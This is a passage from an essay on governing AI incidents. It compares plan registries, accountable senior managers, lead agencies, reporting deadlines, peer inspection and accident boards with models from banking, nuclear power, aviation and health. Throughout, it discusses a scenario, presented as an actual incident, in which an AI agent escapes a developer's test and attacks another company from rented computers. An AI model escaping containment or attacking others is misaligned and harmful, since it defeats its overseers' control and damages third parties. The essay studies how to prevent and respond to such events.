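An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but can't improve itself. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans in a standard form, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and run exercises to test the plans. Lessons from exercises and real incidents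 would go back into the library. Plans that might help an attacker would be visible only to the parties involved and the authority.

Suppose an AI agent escapes during a test and attacks another company from rented computers. The developer plans to stop the agent as soon as somebody reports the attack. The cloud company plans to suspend the agent's account when the developer asks. The victim plans to report the attack to the developer once it knows whose agent is responsible, which only the cloud company can tell it. Each plan sounds reasonable, but together they leave everyone waiting. Comparing the plans would reveal this before an attack. The scenario is plausible, since OpenAI itself reported that the victim alerted it in July 2026.

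Mengesha suggests several incentives. A company with a good plan might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts, or more lenient treatment from regulators. It might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. If shutting down a service would cost the company $20 million, it would lose less by forfeiting a $5 million bond. A $30 million bond would give it a reason to shut the service down, but also a reason to define its trigger so narrowly that nothing ever meets it.

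No one has tested the registry. Mengesha thinks transparency might be enough to improve coordination substantially, even without legal commitments. He cites the climate experiments on uncertain thresholds to support his general argument, but they partly count against this claim. In the first experiment, cooperation collapsed even though participants could announce how much they intended to contribute. Announcing plans is more likely to help when the parties already want the same thing, as they do once an agent is loose.

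Filing plans could even delay a task that needs only one volunteer, such as repairing the shared tool, if a company files a plan to do it and then doesn't. Mengesha himself warns that companies may file detailed plans they can't or won't carry out, and that industry or officials may capture the panel that chooses the scenarios. But a trial would need only a few scenarios, some willing companies, a reviewing body and regular exercises, and it could begin in one country.

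Some developers' plans already depend on what others do. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower its safeguards if another company passes a capability threshold without such safeguards. Rivals who read this rule learn that their own carelessness may lead others to be careless too. This could make them more careful, or it could only tell them what to expect.

### Naming a senior manager

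After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to insurers and other financial firms.

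The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, describes how the regime works in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). A bank must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve the manager's appointment. A senior manager must take on each compulsory responsibility, such as the bank's approach to outsourcing or to whistleblowers. The bank must also map who is responsible for what, which makes a missing duty easier to see. Managers must take reasonable steps to prevent failures in their own area, but they don't have to prevent every one.

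In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers said the regime had changed behaviour for the better, and about 95% of firms saw a positive effect. But the PRA was evaluating its own policy by questioning people it supervises, and Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms the PRA regulates. The PRA found less evidence of consequences, since firms made only limited use of formal notices of misconduct and the regime had not clearly led to larger or more frequent pay cuts. An industry survey of 60 senior managers, reported in Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, also found that banks had become more cautious. All these results depend on what people said about their own conduct, so they can't show whether banks fail less often.

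The regime also produced paperwork. In another industry survey, some respondents told UK Finance, the banks' trade association, that managers had come to focus on recording decisions rather than on their firm's culture. Firms must also certify every year that staff in risky roles below senior management are fit for their jobs. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that large firms carry out thousands of these assessments and that several respondents called the certificate a formality. Most respondents to the Treasury's consultation wanted to remove this requirement from the law, though many of them were firms that bear its cost. The government plans to do so and to halve the regime's overall burden while keeping senior managers accountable, but Parliament must still pass the legislation.

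A similar rule could have helped inside OpenAI, which alone designed and ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. One officer would have been responsible for containing the test agents and would have had a personal reason to ask what happened when they got out. The rule would do less for the shared tool, because each of the five companies would name an officer for the safety of its own agents, and those officers could still wait for one another to repair the tool. Somebody outside the companies would have to assign the repair.

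British banks also can't operate without authorisation, and regulators can refuse to approve their managers. Few governments have such power over AI developers. If a developer needs no licence, it can give the title to a junior executive, and nobody can object until something goes wrong.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

A duty can also fall on someone who has no power to carry it out. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. Ryan and colleagues describe a similar "liability sink", though Elish's term emphasizes who benefits.

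After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, though its engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame because she had been looking at her phone, but she was also alone in the car for long stretches with almost nothing to do, and people are bad at staying alert under those conditions.

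Naming a senior manager should reduce this danger, because the duty falls on someone who controls staff and money. It won't if a developer names a head of safety who can't delay a release or stop a training run. A regulator could check whether the manager has that power by asking what she has delayed or stopped in the past year. A manager who has never stopped anything may work at a careful company, but she should still be able to show that others would have obeyed her.

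Fear of blame can also make people hide mistakes. Ryan and colleagues favour what safety engineers call a just culture, in which staff can report incidents without fear of unfair blame. They also argue that a written record of each person's duties can protect an engineer who did her work properly. But the record could also become the kind of defensive paper trail that UK Finance's members complained about, so its value depends on whether anyone uses it to find missing duties before an accident.

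### Lead agencies and reporting deadlines

A government can also make an agency responsible for a whole industry. The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency, such as the Department of Energy for the power supply. Mengesha describes these agencies as bringing owners and operators together through permanent channels for sharing information. A company with a warning then has somebody to call, but the agency does not always have the power to act on the warning. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency, the lead agency for water, told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of public water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October.

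AI fits badly into this system because the same model can serve every sector. If the tumour model that 100 hospitals share also helped run power stations, the health department and the energy department could each look after its own users and leave the model to the other. A lead agency for AI would need authority over the developer and good relations with the agencies that oversee the developer's customers.

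The International Health Regulations, which bind most of the world's countries, add a deadline. A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event by answering four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. If the answer to any two is yes, the event may be an international emergency, and the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. WHO can also ask the country to confirm reports from other sources.

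A fast report doesn't guarantee a fast response. WHO learned of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August, when the disease had killed more than 900 people in West Africa. Reporting can also harm the country that does it. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. Countries face no penalty for staying silent, so governments that follow the regulations accept a likely loss for everyone else's benefit. Mengesha notes that countries' capacity to carry out the regulations has also lagged behind their formal commitments, and he takes this as a reason to start building such capacity for AI early.

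AI developers face the same disincentive, since an honest report may lead to a lawsuit or help a competitor. Outsiders are also less likely to discover an unreported AI incident than an unreported outbreak. A new disease brings patients to many doctors, any of whom may raise the alarm, but an agent that misbehaves inside a company's systems may leave traces only in that company's records. A reporting deadline for AI would therefore need some way to find unreported incidents, such as audits that governments could require by law or the evaluators developers have promised to admit.

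### Inspection by other companies

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies, who can recognise bad practice that an official might miss. INPO grades each plant and presents the results privately to the industry's chief executives, so a poor grade is embarrassing. It can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the companies' shared insurer takes the grades into account when setting them.

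Each company had a strong reason to care about the others, because another accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry. The five companies in the original example are in the same position. INPO changed the incentives because it had the job of finding the weakest plant and pressuring its owner.

Serious incidents at American plants became much rarer over the following decades. Some of the credit belongs to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also tightened its rules after the accident. INPO sometimes needed the commission's help. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer inspection seems to work best when a regulator has the power to close a plant. Companies speak more openly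 to INPO when their grades stay private, but this secrecy means the public can't tell whether the inspectors have become too friendly with the people they inspect.

An INPO for AI would face two further difficulties. Most American power companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so an engineer visiting another company's plant learned little that would help win its customers. An inspector from Google who looked inside OpenAI might learn how to build a better product, and the visit could raise antitrust questions. Nuclear engineers also had a fairly good idea of what a well-run reactor looked like. AI developers don't yet have an agreed standard for containing capable agents, so inspectors might spread common practices even if those were poor. Embedded evaluators who don't work for a rival avoid the problem of competition, but they still lack an agreed standard.

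### Standing teams and advisory panels

Aviation offers the best-known example of several disciplines working together under one authority. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents with its own staff and budget. It can demand evidence from companies and send specialists in engines, weather, air traffic control and human behaviour to the same crash. These specialists produce a joint account of what happened, so the findings don't depend on any one specialist's explanation.

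The board also investigates some road accidents, including the one in Tempe. Its 2019 report gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and said Arizona's oversight of automated vehicles had been insufficient. The criminal case ended with the conviction of one person. The investigation reached further because the board's job is to prevent the next accident, while a court has to decide whether a particular defendant broke the law. To keep the two apart, American law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

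An advisory panel has much less power. In 2022, the American company Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for armed drones in schools. Most of its AI ethics board had already opposed even a limited police trial of a similar drone. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The board had the right mix of expertise but no say over the budget or the work, and it influenced the decision mainly through the resignations.

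Even the safety board can only recommend changes. A fuel tank explosion on TWA Flight 800 killed 230 people in 1996. The board soon called for measures to make such tanks less flammable, but the Federal Aviation Administration didn't require them on new and existing airliners until 2008. Because investigators are separate from the regulator, they can criticise it, but they can't order anyone to remove the dangers they find. If the regulator had to accept each recommendation or publish its reasons for rejecting it by a deadline, it would at least be clear who had decided not to act.

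American airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials also work together before accidents happen. They formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s to study accident data, choose safety measures and track whether its members adopted them. The team aimed to cut the risk of death in commercial aviation by 80% within ten years and reported a reduction of 83%. Aircraft and navigation equipment were improving anyway, so the team can't claim the whole reduction. Still, the team shows that competitors can share safety work for a long time when each member has specific tasks and the others check its progress.

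Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Los Angeles Times (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026) that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant failures of AI. This may be partly because a crash is impossible to hide and easy to recognise as a failure. Airliners also carry recorders that survive the crash, and the law gives investigators access to them. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn what its agents had done. A standing board for AI could require developers to keep records of what their agents do and hand over those records after an incident. It would need its own machine learning experts to read the records, and psychologists and economists to ask why the people in charge had thought a test was safe enough to run.
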